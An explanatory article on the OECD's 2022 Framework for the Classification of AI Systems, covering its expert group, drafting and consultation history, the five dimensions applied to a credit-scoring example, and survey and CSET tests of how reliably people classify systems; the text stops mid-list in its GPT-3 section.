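# The OECD expert group on classifying AI systems and its 2022 framework

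## The expert group and how the framework was drafted

The OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems is a structured set of questions for describing an artificial intelligence system. The questions cover who uses the system and whom it affects, what data it runs on, how its model works, and what happens with its output. More than 60 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society worked on the framework for two years before the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published it on 22 February 2022. The OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, and its recommendations carry political but not legal force.

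A credit-scoring program, a self-driving car and an algorithm that recommends videos to children are all AI systems, but their mistakes do different kinds of harm. A wrong credit score can keep someone from getting a loan, a wrong turn can kill, and a wrong recommendation can show a child an unsuitable video. Rules that suit one system suit the others badly, and policy makers had no common way to describe the differences. The OECD (2022) introduced the framework with nearly the same comparison, using a virtual assistant in place of the credit scorer. A useful description has to cover the setting as well as the software. The OECD's project page notes that facial recognition works well for unlocking a phone but can infringe human rights when used elsewhere.

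### The 2019 principles and definition

The expert group took its policy goals from the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in May 2019. Forty-two countries endorsed the principles, according to *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2021), a submission from a privacy group in Washington. Five of the ten principles are values for anyone who builds or runs AI: benefit to people and planet; human rights, privacy and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The other five are policies for governments on research investment, data and computing, regulation, jobs and skills, and international cooperation. The group linked the framework's criteria, which are its individual questions, to these principles. For example, whether a system's users have any training bears on accountability, transparency and safety.

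The OECD had also defined an AI system in 2019 as a machine-based system that can influence its environment by producing recommendations, predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives. Such a system perceives an environment through data or other input, abstracts what it perceives into a model, and uses the model to formulate options for outcomes. The framework's main headings, called dimensions, follow these steps from input through model to output.

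The expert group replaced "interpret" with "use" in the step about models, to avoid confusion with the technical term "interpretability". It also replaced "decisions" with "other outcomes" in the list of outputs because, according to a note in the OECD report, an AI system does not make an actual decision, which is the remit of its human creators. That is more a view about responsibility than a description of software, and it fits poorly with one of the framework's own criteria, action autonomy, which records how far a system acts on its own output without a human. The OECD's slides for the launch event, *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), still have "decisions" in the definition, and governments kept the word when they revised the official text in 2023.

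### Who was in the group

The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, made up of delegates from member governments, agreed in July 2019 to create an informal Network of Experts on AI. The committee wanted to repeat the approach of the year before, when an informal expert group did the preparatory work for the AI Principles. The network started in February 2020 and had more than 200 members by 2021 (OECD, 2021). One of its working groups dealt with classification.

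Three people co-chaired the expert group for most of its existence: Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, Dewey Murdick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and Jack Clark. The report's acknowledgements list Clark under the AI company Anthropic, while its membership list, Annex C, lists him under Stanford's AI Index and gives his term as 2020–21. Annex C also includes a fourth co-chair, Sebastian Hallensleben of the German engineering association VDE. He was an ordinary member in the June 2021 list, so he probably took over from Clark.

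Karine Perset of the OECD secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, led the drafting. Her colleagues wrote key sections with the co-chairs and a few outsiders from CSET, GitHub and the University of Oxford. Funding came through an OECD programme on AI and work, which the German Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs supports. Two members of the group, Judith Peterka and Michael Schoenstein, worked in that ministry's policy lab.

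Annex C contains 75 names, sorted by the constituency each person belonged to:

| Constituency | Members |
|---|---|
| National delegations | 31 |
| Civil society and academia | 15 |
| Business | 12 |
| Technical community | 9 |
| European Commission | 6 |
| Other intergovernmental bodies | 2 |

The United States had eight people in the national delegations and Japan had five. Brazil, Egypt, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, which are not OECD members, were also represented, but China was not. Four of the European Commission's six representatives (Kilian Gross, Juha Heikkilä, Tatjana Evas and Irina Orssich) came from DG Connect, the department in charge of the EU's AI Act. The other two, Emilia Gómez and Giuditta de Prato, came from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Elham Tabassi and Mark Latonero represented the US National Institute of Standards and Technology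 (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance.

When these people joined matters for tracing the framework's influence on European or American rules. The membership list in the consultation draft (OECD, 2021) already includes Tabassi, Gómez and de Prato, but not Latonero or any of the four DG Connect officials. The Commission's policy side is represented only by an adviser, Eric Badique. If the list was current, the officials closest to the AI Act joined after most of the framework had been drafted.

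The group's membership favoured people who write or study rules. Eleven of the fifteen members in the civil society and academia column worked at universities or business schools, which left few places for organisations that represent borrowers, patients or job applicants. Annex C lists no trade unions, although unions belong to the wider network. Union officials from France and Sweden are listed only among the participants in the public consultation. The absence of unions is a serious gap because the project received labour ministry money and its framework includes a criterion on job displacement.

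Under the OECD's 2024 terms of reference, expert groups of this kind are advisory. Their members do not represent the organisation or take official decisions. The secretariat drafts the reports. Co-chairs seek full consensus, meaning nobody speaks against a text, but may settle for a broad majority. If the group worked the same way in 2020 and 2021, members could have had reservations about parts of the framework, which the OECD presented as the group's consensus.

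### Drafting, 2020 to 2022

The work began at a meeting in Paris on 27 February 2020, where the agenda focused more on statistics than on regulation. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explained why AI is hard to define, and an OECD economist described how the organisation had classified other technologies for measurement. One break-out session compared technical taxonomies, including a Microsoft method that automatically sorts AI research into clusters. The other covered uses of AI. In that session, the analyst Kathleen Walch presented her firm Cognilytica's seven recurring "patterns" of AI, which later became a basis for the framework's list of tasks. The stated aim was to reach broad agreement by late 2020 on a way to quantify AI consistently across domains.

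By the autumn of 2020 the group was instead building a tool for describing individual systems to policy makers. It had met by video since May, discussing the AI model and context dimensions in July and the data and output dimensions in early September. On 25 September it applied a full outline of the framework to an existing system. It discussed an interim report for the committee in October and the committee's first reactions in December. In January 2021 it reviewed feedback from government delegates and parliamentarians.

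CSET began testing candidate frameworks while the OECD discussions were still going on, according to an OECD page. The OECD (2021) has also published notes, dated 11 January 2021, that draw on more than 100 trial classifications by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

The public consultation ran from 31 May to 30 June 2021. The OECD asked whether the framework should separate core criteria from optional ones, which criteria belonged in each group, and whether people could use the core criteria to classify systems consistently. It also invited people to try the draft on a real system through an online survey. The OECD names 22 organisations whose written comments it found particularly noteworthy, including governments, insurers, technology companies and advocacy groups. The committee approved the revised report by written procedure on 13 January 2022, and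 the OECD launched it on 22 February at a conference on AI and work.

### What changed after the consultation

The draft had four dimensions: Context, Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output. In the final text, the group split Context in two, moving questions about people to a new dimension, People and Planet, and keeping questions about the sector and the business in Economic Context. The group also changed the status of several criteria. It dropped the word "optional" and instead marked some criteria as ones to answer where objective and consistent information is available.

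| Element | June 2021 draft | February 2022 text |
|---|---|---|
| Users, stakeholders, optionality, human rights | Context | People and Planet |
| Well-being | Context, optional | People and Planet, basic criterion that also covers society and the environment |
| Job displacement | Task and Output, neither core nor optional | People and Planet, where information is available |
| Critical functions; business model | Context, optional | Economic Context, basic criteria |
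| Data quality | Data and Input, optional | Data and Input, where information is available |
| How the model is developed and maintained | Absent | AI Model, where information is available |
| Risk assessment | Illustrative chapter | Short section on next steps |

The OECD credits the consultation with "significant revisions and improvements" but does not say which comments led to which changes, so the reasons have to be inferred by comparing texts. The evidence that comments influenced the framework is strongest for well-being. Little (2022), in *Public consultation*, wrote on behalf of the standards body IEEE SA that well-being should not be optional. She also asked for human rights and well-being to come first in the draft's diagram of Context, where they were last, below industrial sector and business function. EPIC wanted no optional criteria, and two other commenters wanted well-being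 in the core set. In the final text, well-being is a basic criterion, and a new fifth dimension, People and Planet, comes first in the table of dimensions. Little had not proposed a fifth dimension, but adding it produced the order she had asked for.

The "Planet" half likely came from Chile's Ministry of Economy, Development and Tourism (2021). In *Comments from Ministry of Economy, Development and Tourism to OECD Framework*, the ministry complained that the draft counted environmental damage only where it hurt people, and asked for it to be treated independently. It also asked for a distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders, and between people who know they are dealing with AI and people who do not. The final text includes both distinctions. It does not include the decommissioning stage that the ministry wanted added to the system life cycle, and still treats retirement as a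 decision that may be made at any point during operation.

Other borrowings are easier to prove because the final report keeps much of the original wording. In *Comments to OECD framework for the classification of AI systems*, Tolan, Hupont and colleagues (2022) at the Joint Research Centre warned about data collected for one purpose and then used for another. They cited a health tool that was meant to predict who would get sicker but learned from how much care people used, and so favoured white patients over equally sick black patients. The final report repeats their general warning almost word for word but omits the example. BSA (2021), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, proposed a new criterion on whether a developer gives all customers the same model, lets them adapt it, or builds one to order. It argued that the more customised the model, the more responsibility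 the customer has for managing risk. The group adopted the criterion but changed BSA's "bespoke" to "tailored".

The consultation was not entirely independent of the expert group, however. Gómez signed the Joint Research Centre's comments and was a member of the group. IEEE also had a member in it, and CSET provided a co-chair, tested the draft and commented on it.

Some objections had little effect on the final text. Tolan and colleagues thought a criterion should not be optional just because the answer is hard to find. They gave the example of data quality, which they said determines whether a system is fair and robust. The final text keeps data quality optional because it is hard to assess. Tolan and colleagues also wanted a scale, from narrow to broad, for how general a system is. The group instead added a paragraph to say that no single indicator of generality exists and to name three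 criteria that together can suggest it. EPIC asked for rules on who must complete the assessment, at what stage, and how this would be enforced. The group left these questions outside the framework's scope.

In *Comparison of the OECD's AI Systems Classification Framework*, written for the Canadian government, Deshaies (2021) preferred the term "characterisation" to "classification", because "classification" suggests that a system ends up with a single label, whereas the framework yields a set of characteristics. Canada's own Algorithmic Impact Assessment does assign a single label, an impact level from I to IV that determines which safeguards apply. The OECD kept "classification" in the title, but wrote in the final report that the framework's purpose is to "characterise" systems. It also took up his suggestion that governments use the framework in public registers of algorithms.

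Two changes lack a documented explanation. Job displacement fits naturally among effects on people, but none of the comments described here asked for it to be moved there. The group also rewrote the sample checklist of human rights, and the new version omits the draft's row for privacy. The one-line description of the human rights criterion still mentions privacy.

The largest cut was the chapter in which the group showed how answers to the framework could be used to sort systems by risk. In the draft, the group called this approach illustrative and made further work conditional on positive feedback. The feedback included criticism from the Future of Life Institute (2022). In *FLI Position Paper on the OECD Survey to classify AI systems*, the institute tried the survey on a language model that writes personalised posts to discourage people from voting, and concluded that a provider could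 easily get a high-risk system rated as low risk without explicitly lying. The group may have dropped the chapter because of this criticism, or because of a concern it had already acknowledged in the draft, that an easy assessment might not be an accurate one.

### After publication

The acknowledgements of the 2022 report call the group the Working Group on AI Classification and Risk, though Annex C still uses the older name. The OECD also planned a method for assessing risk and a common format for reporting AI incidents, events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. In early 2022 the committee turned another expert group, on national AI policies, into an official body, the Working Party on AI Governance, to which the remaining expert groups report. The classification group did not become an official body, and a paper on incidents from the OECD (2024)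 calls it a former group. That paper draws on the work of the classification group and of a newer expert group on AI incidents, whose four co-chairs, Grobelnik, Orssich, Tabassi and Latonero, had all been members of the classification group.

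## The five dimensions, worked through on a credit-scoring system

To classify an AI system with the framework, a user picks one system in one setting, such as the program a bank uses to score loan applicants, and describes it using 37 criteria. Most criteria have a fixed list of answers, and for most criteria the OECD notes which of its AI Principles the answer relates to.

The result is a profile with no total score or risk level. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, call this kind of classification a Matrix. They contrast it with a Ladder, which assigns each system a risk level with duties attached. The German Data Ethics Commission, for example, proposed five levels, from no special measures to a ban. A Matrix keeps more information, so it can help an organisation choose precautions for a particular system. But it takes more staff time, its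 dimensions overlap, and its technical categories can go out of date. Mökander and colleagues think it can inform policy well but may not help an organisation decide which systems its rules should cover.

The OECD distinguishes a system "in the lab", before deployment, from a system "in the field", after it. A credit scorer is in the lab while developers train it on old loans, and in the field once a bank uses it to score new applicants. The Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output dimensions apply at both stages. The other two dimensions, Economic Context and People and Planet, apply in the field because they depend on who uses the system and where. A deployed system's profile may need updating, since the system can spread to new users or learn from new data.

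Curly braces mark the 13 criteria for which objective information may be missing. Developers may treat the information as a trade secret, or nobody may have it yet. The OECD gives a system's effect on well-being as an example of something hard to assess early on, but the well-being criterion has no braces.

The credit-scoring system in the OECD's example estimates whether applicants will repay a loan, using data on past borrowers and a set of human-written rules. These are the OECD's answers, slightly shortened:

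| Dimension | Criterion | Answer for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| People and Planet | Users | Amateur (bank employee) |
| | Affected stakeholders | Consumers, the bank |
| | Optionality and redress | Cannot opt out |
| | Human rights and democratic values | Possible effects on the rule of law, equality, property, economic and social rights |
| | Well-being, society and environment | Possible effects on health, job quality, environment, social connections, civic engagement, education, work-life balance |
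| | {Displacement potential} | Depends on deployment context |
| Economic Context | Industrial sector | Finance and insurance |
| | Business function | Sales, customer service |
| | Business model | For profit |
| | Critical function | Yes |
| | Breadth of deployment | Broad |
| | {Technical maturity} | Level 9 of 9 |
| Data and Input | Collection | Humans and automated sensors |
| | Provenance | Expert, provided, observed, derived |
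| | Dynamic nature | Static, updated from time to time, real-time |
| | Rights | Personal and proprietary |
| | Identifiability | Identified |
| | {Structure} | Structured |
| | {Format} | Standardised |
| | {Scale} | Small or medium |
| | {Quality and appropriateness} | Appropriate, quality unknown |
| AI Model | Information available | Yes |
| | Model type | Hybrid |
| | {Rights} | Proprietary |
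| | {Discriminative or generative} | Discriminative |
| | {One model or several} | "Yes" |
| | Model-building | From data, augmented by human-encoded knowledge |
| | Evolution in the field | Through passive interaction |
| | Central or federated learning | Central |
| | {Development and maintenance} | Context-dependent |
| | {Deterministic or probabilistic} | Deterministic |
| | Transparency and explainability | Context-dependent |
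| Task and Output | Tasks | Forecasting, reasoning with knowledge structures |
| | {Composite system} | Yes |
| | Action autonomy | Low |
| | Core application area | Human language technologies |
| | {Evaluation methods} | Yes |

### People and Planet

This dimension covers the people who use a system and those it affects. Users may be amateurs with no training, practitioners trained on the system, or AI experts. The OECD lists the bank employee as an amateur, but banks usually train staff on their lending software, so "trained practitioner" looks like a better answer.

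Affected stakeholders may be workers, consumers, businesses, government agencies, researchers, or children and other vulnerable groups. Elsewhere in its report, the OECD counts the financial regulator among those affected by credit scoring, but it leaves the regulator out of the profile.

Optionality is the degree to which people can choose not to be subject to a system's effects. There are four possible answers:

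- users cannot opt out of the system's output
- users can opt out of it
- users can challenge or correct it
- users can reverse it afterwards

These answers combine avoiding a system with contesting its results, which are separate matters. A loan applicant who has to accept scoring might still be able to get a mistake corrected. The OECD answers only that people cannot opt out, which doesn't settle whether they can contest a score. The wording is also awkward, because the "users" of a credit scorer are bank employees, while the people who cannot opt out are the applicants.

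The OECD's human rights checklist has nine items, including free expression, equality and property. The only choices are "outcome-dependent" and "no impact", so the answers do not show whether an effect is good or bad, or how large it is. The policy concern is that people need explanations and a way to appeal when a system affects their rights. The OECD adds that people broadly agree a credit score should not be the only decisive factor in a decision that significantly affects someone's life.

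The well-being checklist covers nine areas of life. The OECD marks seven of them for credit scoring, including civic engagement and the quality of the environment, but leaves out "housing" and "income and wealth". A refused mortgage affects those two areas most directly, so the omission is probably a mistake.

Displacement potential is high for tasks with clearly defined processes and outputs, and low for tasks that involve new situations, personal contact or irregular objects. It is zero where humans could not do the work with the same accuracy or at the same scale. The OECD lists credit analysts as an example of high potential, but its answer for credit scoring is "depends on deployment context". It cautions that high potential does not mean replacement is likely.

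### Economic Context

Economic Context covers the organisation and industry in which a system runs, including who operates it. For a credit scorer, the operator is probably the bank's IT department. The framework takes the sector from the United Nations' standard list of industries and the business function from a list of 14, such as sales, logistics and human resources. Function matters because similar software can raise different issues. A forecast that helps plan deliveries affects people's lives less than one that helps decide whom to hire. The list of functions has no entry for assessing credit risk, which may be why the OECD chose sales and customer service for credit scoring.

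The framework divides business models into for-profit, non-profit and public service, and divides for-profit models further into subscription, advertising and other models. The business model can indicate what a system optimises for. A service funded by advertising, for instance, may try to maximise the time people spend on it.

A function is critical if its interruption would seriously harm people's health, safety or security, essential services, or prosperity more broadly. The OECD gives two tests:

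- The system operates in a critical sector or infrastructure, such as energy, transport, water, health, digital infrastructure or finance.
- The system performs or serves a critical function regardless of its sector, such as conducting elections, maintaining supply chains, enforcing the law, providing medical care or supporting the financial system.

Credit scoring passes the sector test because it belongs to finance. Time-tracking software in a bank would pass too, but the OECD says such software is not critical. To decide whether credit scoring is critical, a regulator would therefore also need to know whether the bank could keep lending during an outage, for example by having staff assess applications themselves.

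Breadth of deployment is rated as pilot, narrow, broad or widespread. "Narrow" covers one company or a small region, "broad" one sector across several countries, and "widespread" several countries and sectors. A scorer at a single bank would therefore usually be narrow. The OECD answers "broad", which fits credit scoring as an industry practice, so the example describes a type of system more than one deployed system. That also explains why several other answers depend on context.

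The framework rates technical maturity on a nine-level scale that NASA developed, from basic principles (level 1) to a finished system in operation (level 9). Maturity is relevant to safety, accountability and research investment.

### Data and Input

Data and Input covers both the data used to build a system and the data it processes in operation. The people responsible are those who collect, clean, label and document the data. The OECD distinguishes five kinds of provenance, which can overlap:

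- Expert input is human knowledge written down as rules or other structures. In credit scoring, these are the lender's rules.
- Provided data come from people or organisations that know they are supplying them, such as the personal details on a loan application.
- Observed data come from watching behaviour, either by a person or by an automated device. The OECD's credit example is payment history.
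- Synthetic data usually come from computer simulations, such as simulated car accidents. The credit scorer uses none.
- Derived data are new data calculated from other data, such as an existing credit rating.

The provenance of data matters for privacy because people are more aware of some kinds of data about them than others. An applicant knows what they wrote on a form but may not know what a lender has inferred from their payments.

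In the OECD's credit examples, gender is static data, salary is updated from time to time, and daily payments are updated in real time. The OECD does not discuss whether a lender should use gender at all, although the same profile warns of possible effects on equality. Removing gender would not necessarily prevent those effects. As the OECD notes in its discussion of personal data, AI systems can infer things about people from other information, such as their location or what they buy.

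Data may also be proprietary, public or personal, or more than one of these. Personal data have five levels of identifiability:

- identified data, which clearly belong to a specific person
- pseudonymised data, where only the party that assigned the aliases can reverse them
- unlinked pseudonymised data, where nobody can restore the link
- anonymised data, altered so that there is reasonable confidence nobody can identify a person
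- aggregated data, which combine many people and contain no individual entries

Credit scoring uses identified data, which calls for stronger legal and technical protection.

The remaining criteria are all in braces. Structured data are easier to audit than free text or images, and standard formats make data easier to reuse. The scale categories leave a gap between "medium", which means hundreds of gigabytes, and "large", which means tens of petabytes, so a five-terabyte dataset has no obvious place. Data quality depends on whether a dataset suits its purpose and represents the population, and whether it is large enough, complete and mostly free of errors. The OECD's answer for the credit-scoring system is "quality unknown", though data quality may be the most important criterion in the dimension for a lender, because a model trained on unrepresentative borrowers can misjudge everyone else.

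### AI Model

The AI Model dimension covers how developers build a model and how it produces results. There are three model types:

- Symbolic models apply logic and rules that humans have written.
- Statistical models, such as neural networks, find patterns in data.
- Hybrid models combine the two.

The type of model matters because people can often check written rules for errors but may find it impossible to follow how a neural network works. The OECD classifies the credit scorer as hybrid because it combines lending rules with patterns from past loans.

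The framework separately classifies models by how they acquire knowledge. Developers may encode human knowledge, train the model on data, or do both. Training may use labelled examples, unlabelled examples, a mixture, or trial and error. Developers may train the model in one place or across many devices. Training across devices can protect privacy because the data isn't copied to a central store.

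The OECD says the credit model keeps changing after deployment through "passive interaction", which means adapting to a stream of data that the system cannot affect, such as stock prices. This is doubtful, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so the scores partly determine which repayment records the model later receives. "Active interaction", where a model receives data based on its own interactions, describes this at least as well.

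Another criterion separates discriminative models, which predict labels for data, from generative models, which produce new examples. A deterministic model gives a single outcome, while a probabilistic one also quantifies uncertainty, so its results may be harder to reproduce. The OECD answers "Yes" to the question of whether the system has one model or several, which could mean either.

The criteria on available information and licensing cover what outsiders can learn about a model and who controls it. The development and maintenance criterion, adapted from BSA's proposal, helps divide responsibility between a developer and its customers. Transparency and explainability depend on whether people know they are dealing with AI and can understand and challenge a result. The OECD leaves the answer on transparency and explainability "context-dependent", although it is the answer a rejected applicant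 would need most.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, criticise how the OECD separates a model from a system. The OECD defines a model as a representation of a system's environment, but also writes that models "interact with" that environment. Sun and colleagues consider this a mistake, because a model only produces an output, which other parts of the system act on. For modern neural networks, they would limit the model to its architecture and trained parameters, and count everything else, including the interface, as part of the system. The minimum score for getting a loan would then be part of the system. This affects who is responsible, because the AI Model dimension points to developers, while the bank may have set the minimum itself.

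### Task and Output

The last dimension covers what a system does and what happens with the result. It points to system integrators, who put the system into operation and connect it with existing software. The OECD lists seven tasks, adapted from the Cognilytica patterns:

- Recognition sorts data such as images, sound or text into categories.
- Event detection finds patterns and anomalies, such as possible fraud.
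- Forecasting predicts future outcomes from past and present behaviour.
- Personalisation builds a profile of an individual and adapts to that person over time.
- Interaction support interprets and creates content for conversations between people and machines, as in chatbots.
- Goal-driven optimisation finds the best solution for a set goal, such as winning a game or planning deliveries.
- Reasoning with knowledge structures infers possible outcomes through modelling and simulation, as in expert systems.

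The policy issues vary with the task. Personalisation can contribute to echo chambers, for instance, and a chatbot may need to disclose that it is a machine. Credit scoring is mainly forecasting, and the OECD suggests that some forecasting systems need a human involved for accountability. The OECD treats content generation as a composite system, combining several tasks, rather than listing it as a separate task.

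Action autonomy has four levels, based on a typology from aviation:

- None: the system cannot act on its output, and a human uses or ignores it at will.
- Low: the system acts if a human agrees.
- Medium: the system acts unless a human vetoes.
- High: the system acts without human involvement.

The OECD rates the autonomy of credit scoring as low, but if bank employees are free to ignore the score, the correct rating would be "none". Sun and colleagues trace the difficulty to the OECD's 2019 work, which counts a credit scorer as a complete AI system only if the system includes the bank staff who approve or refuse the loan. They argue that people often get around this ambiguity by calling such systems AI with low autonomy.

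A formal right to overrule a score may also have little effect in practice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies scores to banks, which then approve or refuse loans. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice nevertheless treated the score itself as an automated decision. The court relied on a finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. The ruling fits poorly with the expert group's view that AI systems do not make decisions. It also shows a gap in the autonomy criterion, which covers whether a human can reject the output but not how often anyone does.

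The clearest error in the profile is the core application area. The OECD puts credit scoring under human language technologies, which analyse or produce text and speech. The other options are computer vision, robotics, and automation or optimisation. The last explicitly includes forecasting from structured data, which is what the credit scorer does according to the rest of the profile.

The final criterion is whether industry standards or other methods exist for evaluating the system's output. It does not cover whether the operator has used them.

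### Reading the profile as a regulator

A financial regulator would probably notice first that customers cannot opt out of a system that uses identified personal data and may affect equality and economic rights. The system also serves a critical function, so reliability matters as well as fairness. Its low autonomy is more reassuring because a bank employee has to agree to each result, although this only helps if employees sometimes disagree with the system.

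These answers give the regulator good reasons to investigate and some idea of where to start. The regulator could ask for refusal rates by group, the explanations that applicants receive, and the share of scores that staff overrule. The profile contains little of this information. Redress is blank, data quality is unknown, and transparency depends on the context. A profile of one bank's actual system could fill some of these gaps, but the regulator would still need criteria specific to lending. The OECD expected this, and described the framework as a generic base for more detailed lists in fields such as finance and healthcare. Two British health bodies were already adapting it to help sort medical technologies for assessment.

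Other gaps are deliberate. The framework leaves corporate governance, measures to reduce risk, and compliance and enforcement to related work. Two banks using the same software could therefore have the same profile even if only one tested its scores for bias and corrected the problems. The framework also excludes military uses of AI. Its list of industries still includes defence, because defence shares a category with public administration, and an annex of sample applications mentions drone surveillance and command and control.

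## Tests on real systems, and what a classification says about risk

Several of the OECD's own answers for credit scoring are doubtful, so it matters how reliably other people can use the framework. Before publication, the OECD tested it with a public survey and CSET tested it with an experiment. Both tests used earlier versions of the criteria.

### The OECD's survey

The OECD received more than 850 responses to the online survey in its June 2021 consultation, but about 700 were incomplete. 151 people fully classified one of seven systems that the OECD had briefly described, and another 18 classified a system of their own choice.

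For each of the seven systems, the OECD rated how far respondents agreed on 24 criteria, based on the share who gave the same answer. When a question had two possible answers, the OECD called agreement high above 75% and medium above 66%. With three possible answers, the thresholds were 65% and 50%. The OECD published no figures for 13 other criteria, including industrial sector, transparency and evaluation methods.

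| System | Complete responses | Criteria with high agreement, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation engine for online shops | 51 | 4 |
| AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go | 28 | 11 |
| Credit scorer | 26 | 14 |
| Voice assistant | 17 | 7 |
| Tool that rates the quality of face images | 12 | 10 |
| CASTER, which predicts drug interactions | 10 | 11 |
| C-CORE, which finds icebergs in satellite images | 7 | 14 |

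Averaged over the seven systems, agreement was highest for the identifiability of personal data (85%) and lowest for data quality (52%). Agreement was 56% for both action autonomy and the way developers build the model. The survey counted only two possible answers for identifiability, which makes high agreement easier to reach than with the five in the final framework.

The OECD concluded that respondents were "significantly better" at classifying the social and economic criteria consistently than the technical ones. Simple averages are also higher for the social and economic criteria, at about 70% for People and Planet and 71% for Economic Context, against 66% for Data and Input, 65% for AI Model and 64% for Task and Output. But the AI Model average covers only three criteria, and the number of possible answers affects how often people agree. People who guess will agree at least half the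 time when there are two answers, and at least a third of the time when there are three. On questions with two answers, the social and economic criteria nearly tied with the technical ones, at about 75% to 76%. On questions with three, the social and economic criteria led by 67% to 58%. The OECD's conclusion therefore holds for only some of the questions, and the OECD reported no statistical test to support "significantly".

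The OECD also concluded that people agree more about specific applications than about general systems. The credit scorer and AlphaGo Zero did get more high ratings than the voice assistant and the recommendation engine. The results for the smallest groups are harder to interpret because small groups agree by chance more often. If seven people answer a two-option question by flipping coins, the larger side will contain 66% of them on average. The iceberg detector's 14 high ratings are therefore weaker evidence than the credit scorer's 14.

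The OECD used the survey to decide which criteria to put in braces, which mark information that may be unavailable. It said it had marked the criteria on which responses were inconsistent, but it applied this rule unevenly. Autonomy and model type have no braces, despite agreement of only 56% and 59%. The choice between discriminative and generative models has braces despite 80% agreement, perhaps because 31% of respondents were unsure or left it blank.

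### The CSET experiment

Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, also compared people's answers with those of experts, because people can agree on a wrong answer. She worked at CSET and belonged to the OECD expert group, so this was not an outside review. In September and December 2020, 361 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each used one of four candidate frameworks, making 1,831 classifications in total. Frameworks A, B and C, which came out of discussions with the US Department of Homeland Security, had two criteria, autonomy and impact. Framework D had nine criteria and was an early version of the OECD framework, as the OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems* confirms.

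Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65% of people gave the same answer, and accurate if at least 65% gave the experts' answer. Usually three to five experts had classified each system, and they did not always agree. People used Framework D to classify seven systems, five of which also appeared in the OECD's survey. The other two were a missile defence system and a tool that helps aircraft crews find people lost at sea. Of the 63 combinations of system and criterion, 51% were consistent and 48% accurate.

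| Criterion in Framework D | Systems classified accurately, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Task | 6 |
| Critical function | 5 |
| Users | 5 |
| Industrial sector | 4 |
| Impact on individuals | 4 |
| Data collection | 3 |
| Data structure | 2 |
| How the model acquires its abilities | 1 |
| Autonomy | 0 |

These results support the OECD's conclusion more strongly than its own survey does. Respondents were accurate in 18 of 28 cases on the four criteria about context, but in only 6 of 21 on data and the model. They did better on tasks than on the other technical criteria, partly because they could tick as many tasks as they liked. Aiken attributes the poor technical results to a lack of expertise and a lack of information, since companies rarely publish how they structure their data or train their models. More training for users would therefore solve only part of the problem.

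Even the experts' answers were not always a reliable standard. In the experiment, they judged that credit scoring did not perform a critical function, but the OECD judged in its 2022 report that it did. Respondents to the OECD's survey also agreed little on this point. The criterion's sector test probably caused the disagreement.

#### Why autonomy was hard to judge

In all four frameworks, people were better at judging a system's impact than its autonomy. A reader can easily see that a missile defence system could kill someone, but to judge its autonomy, the reader has to know what happens after the system produces its output, and a short description may not make this clear.

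The definitions of autonomy also caused problems. CASTER predicts harmful drug interactions, and scientists then evaluate its predictions. CSET's *Classifying AI Systems* defined medium autonomy in its questionnaire as providing predictions or recommendations for human action, and low autonomy as identifying information for human decision-making. The experts chose low, but 76% of respondents chose medium, which fits the written definition at least as well. The answer would probably be "none" under the OECD's final definitions, because the scientists can ignore the output. The OECD's four final levels depend more clearly on whether a human must approve an action or can veto it. They may work better, but neither test used them.

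Aiken suggests that descriptive labels help. Framework C used "action", "decision" and "perception" in place of high, medium and low, and performed best of the three short frameworks. It also had shorter definitions than Framework A, which could explain part of the improvement. Even with Framework C, people were consistent about autonomy for only two of eight systems, compared with five of eight for impact.

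People classified more accurately when they had what Aiken calls a rubric, a summary table of the possible answers, and the difference was clearer. Half the people using Framework A could consult a rubric while classifying. The others matched the experts 43% of the time, significantly less often than those with the rubric. Aiken then gave a rubric to everyone using the other frameworks, so there was no comparison group to measure how much it helped with Framework D. A rubric for the OECD's 37 criteria would also be much longer than one for two criteria, which fits in a small grid.

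Eleven US government staff also tried the short frameworks and matched the experts 58% of the time, compared with 52% for the Mechanical Turk workers. The sample is tiny, but it gives little reason to think officials would find classification easy.

### AlphaGo Zero: high autonomy, low risk

AlphaGo Zero, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself and plays better than human professionals. It chooses its moves without human approval, so the OECD rates its autonomy as high. A bad move can lose a game, but the OECD records no effect on human rights or well-being, no critical function and only narrow deployment.

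Aiken uses the same system to explain why regulators should consider autonomy and impact together. AlphaGo Zero and a missile defence system both have high autonomy, but only the missile system needs close regulation. A low-autonomy system can also be riskier than AlphaGo Zero. The credit scorer, for instance, needs a bank employee's agreement but can affect whether someone gets a mortgage.

The rest of the AlphaGo Zero profile is less reliable. The OECD assigns the system to human language technologies, computer vision or both, and marks this "to be confirmed", but playing Go is much closer to optimisation. In its 2021 draft, the OECD described the system as evolving through active interaction, which describes self-play during training well. The final report has "passive interaction" instead, although the system's own moves produce its data.

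### GPT-3 and the problem of general-purpose models

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The OECD recognised that developers could use it in any sector, and that a creative-writing tool should be treated differently from one that gives medical advice. It therefore classified GPT-3 in the context of a creative-writing application.

The resulting profile mixes the application with the model. Amateur users, the ability to opt out and the absence of a critical function all suit a writing tool. But the business function of "any" and the possible effects on the rule of law and free elections make more sense for the model as a whole. A regulator could not tell which of these answers would change if a company used GPT-3 to answer patients' questions.

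Several technical answers are wrong or doubtful:

- The OECD calls GPT-3 deterministic, but the model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and normally picks among the likely ones at random, so the same request can produce different answers.
- It says that the model evolves during operation through passive interaction. Examples in a request can change GPT-3's response, but they do not change the trained model, which stays the same until the developer trains it further.
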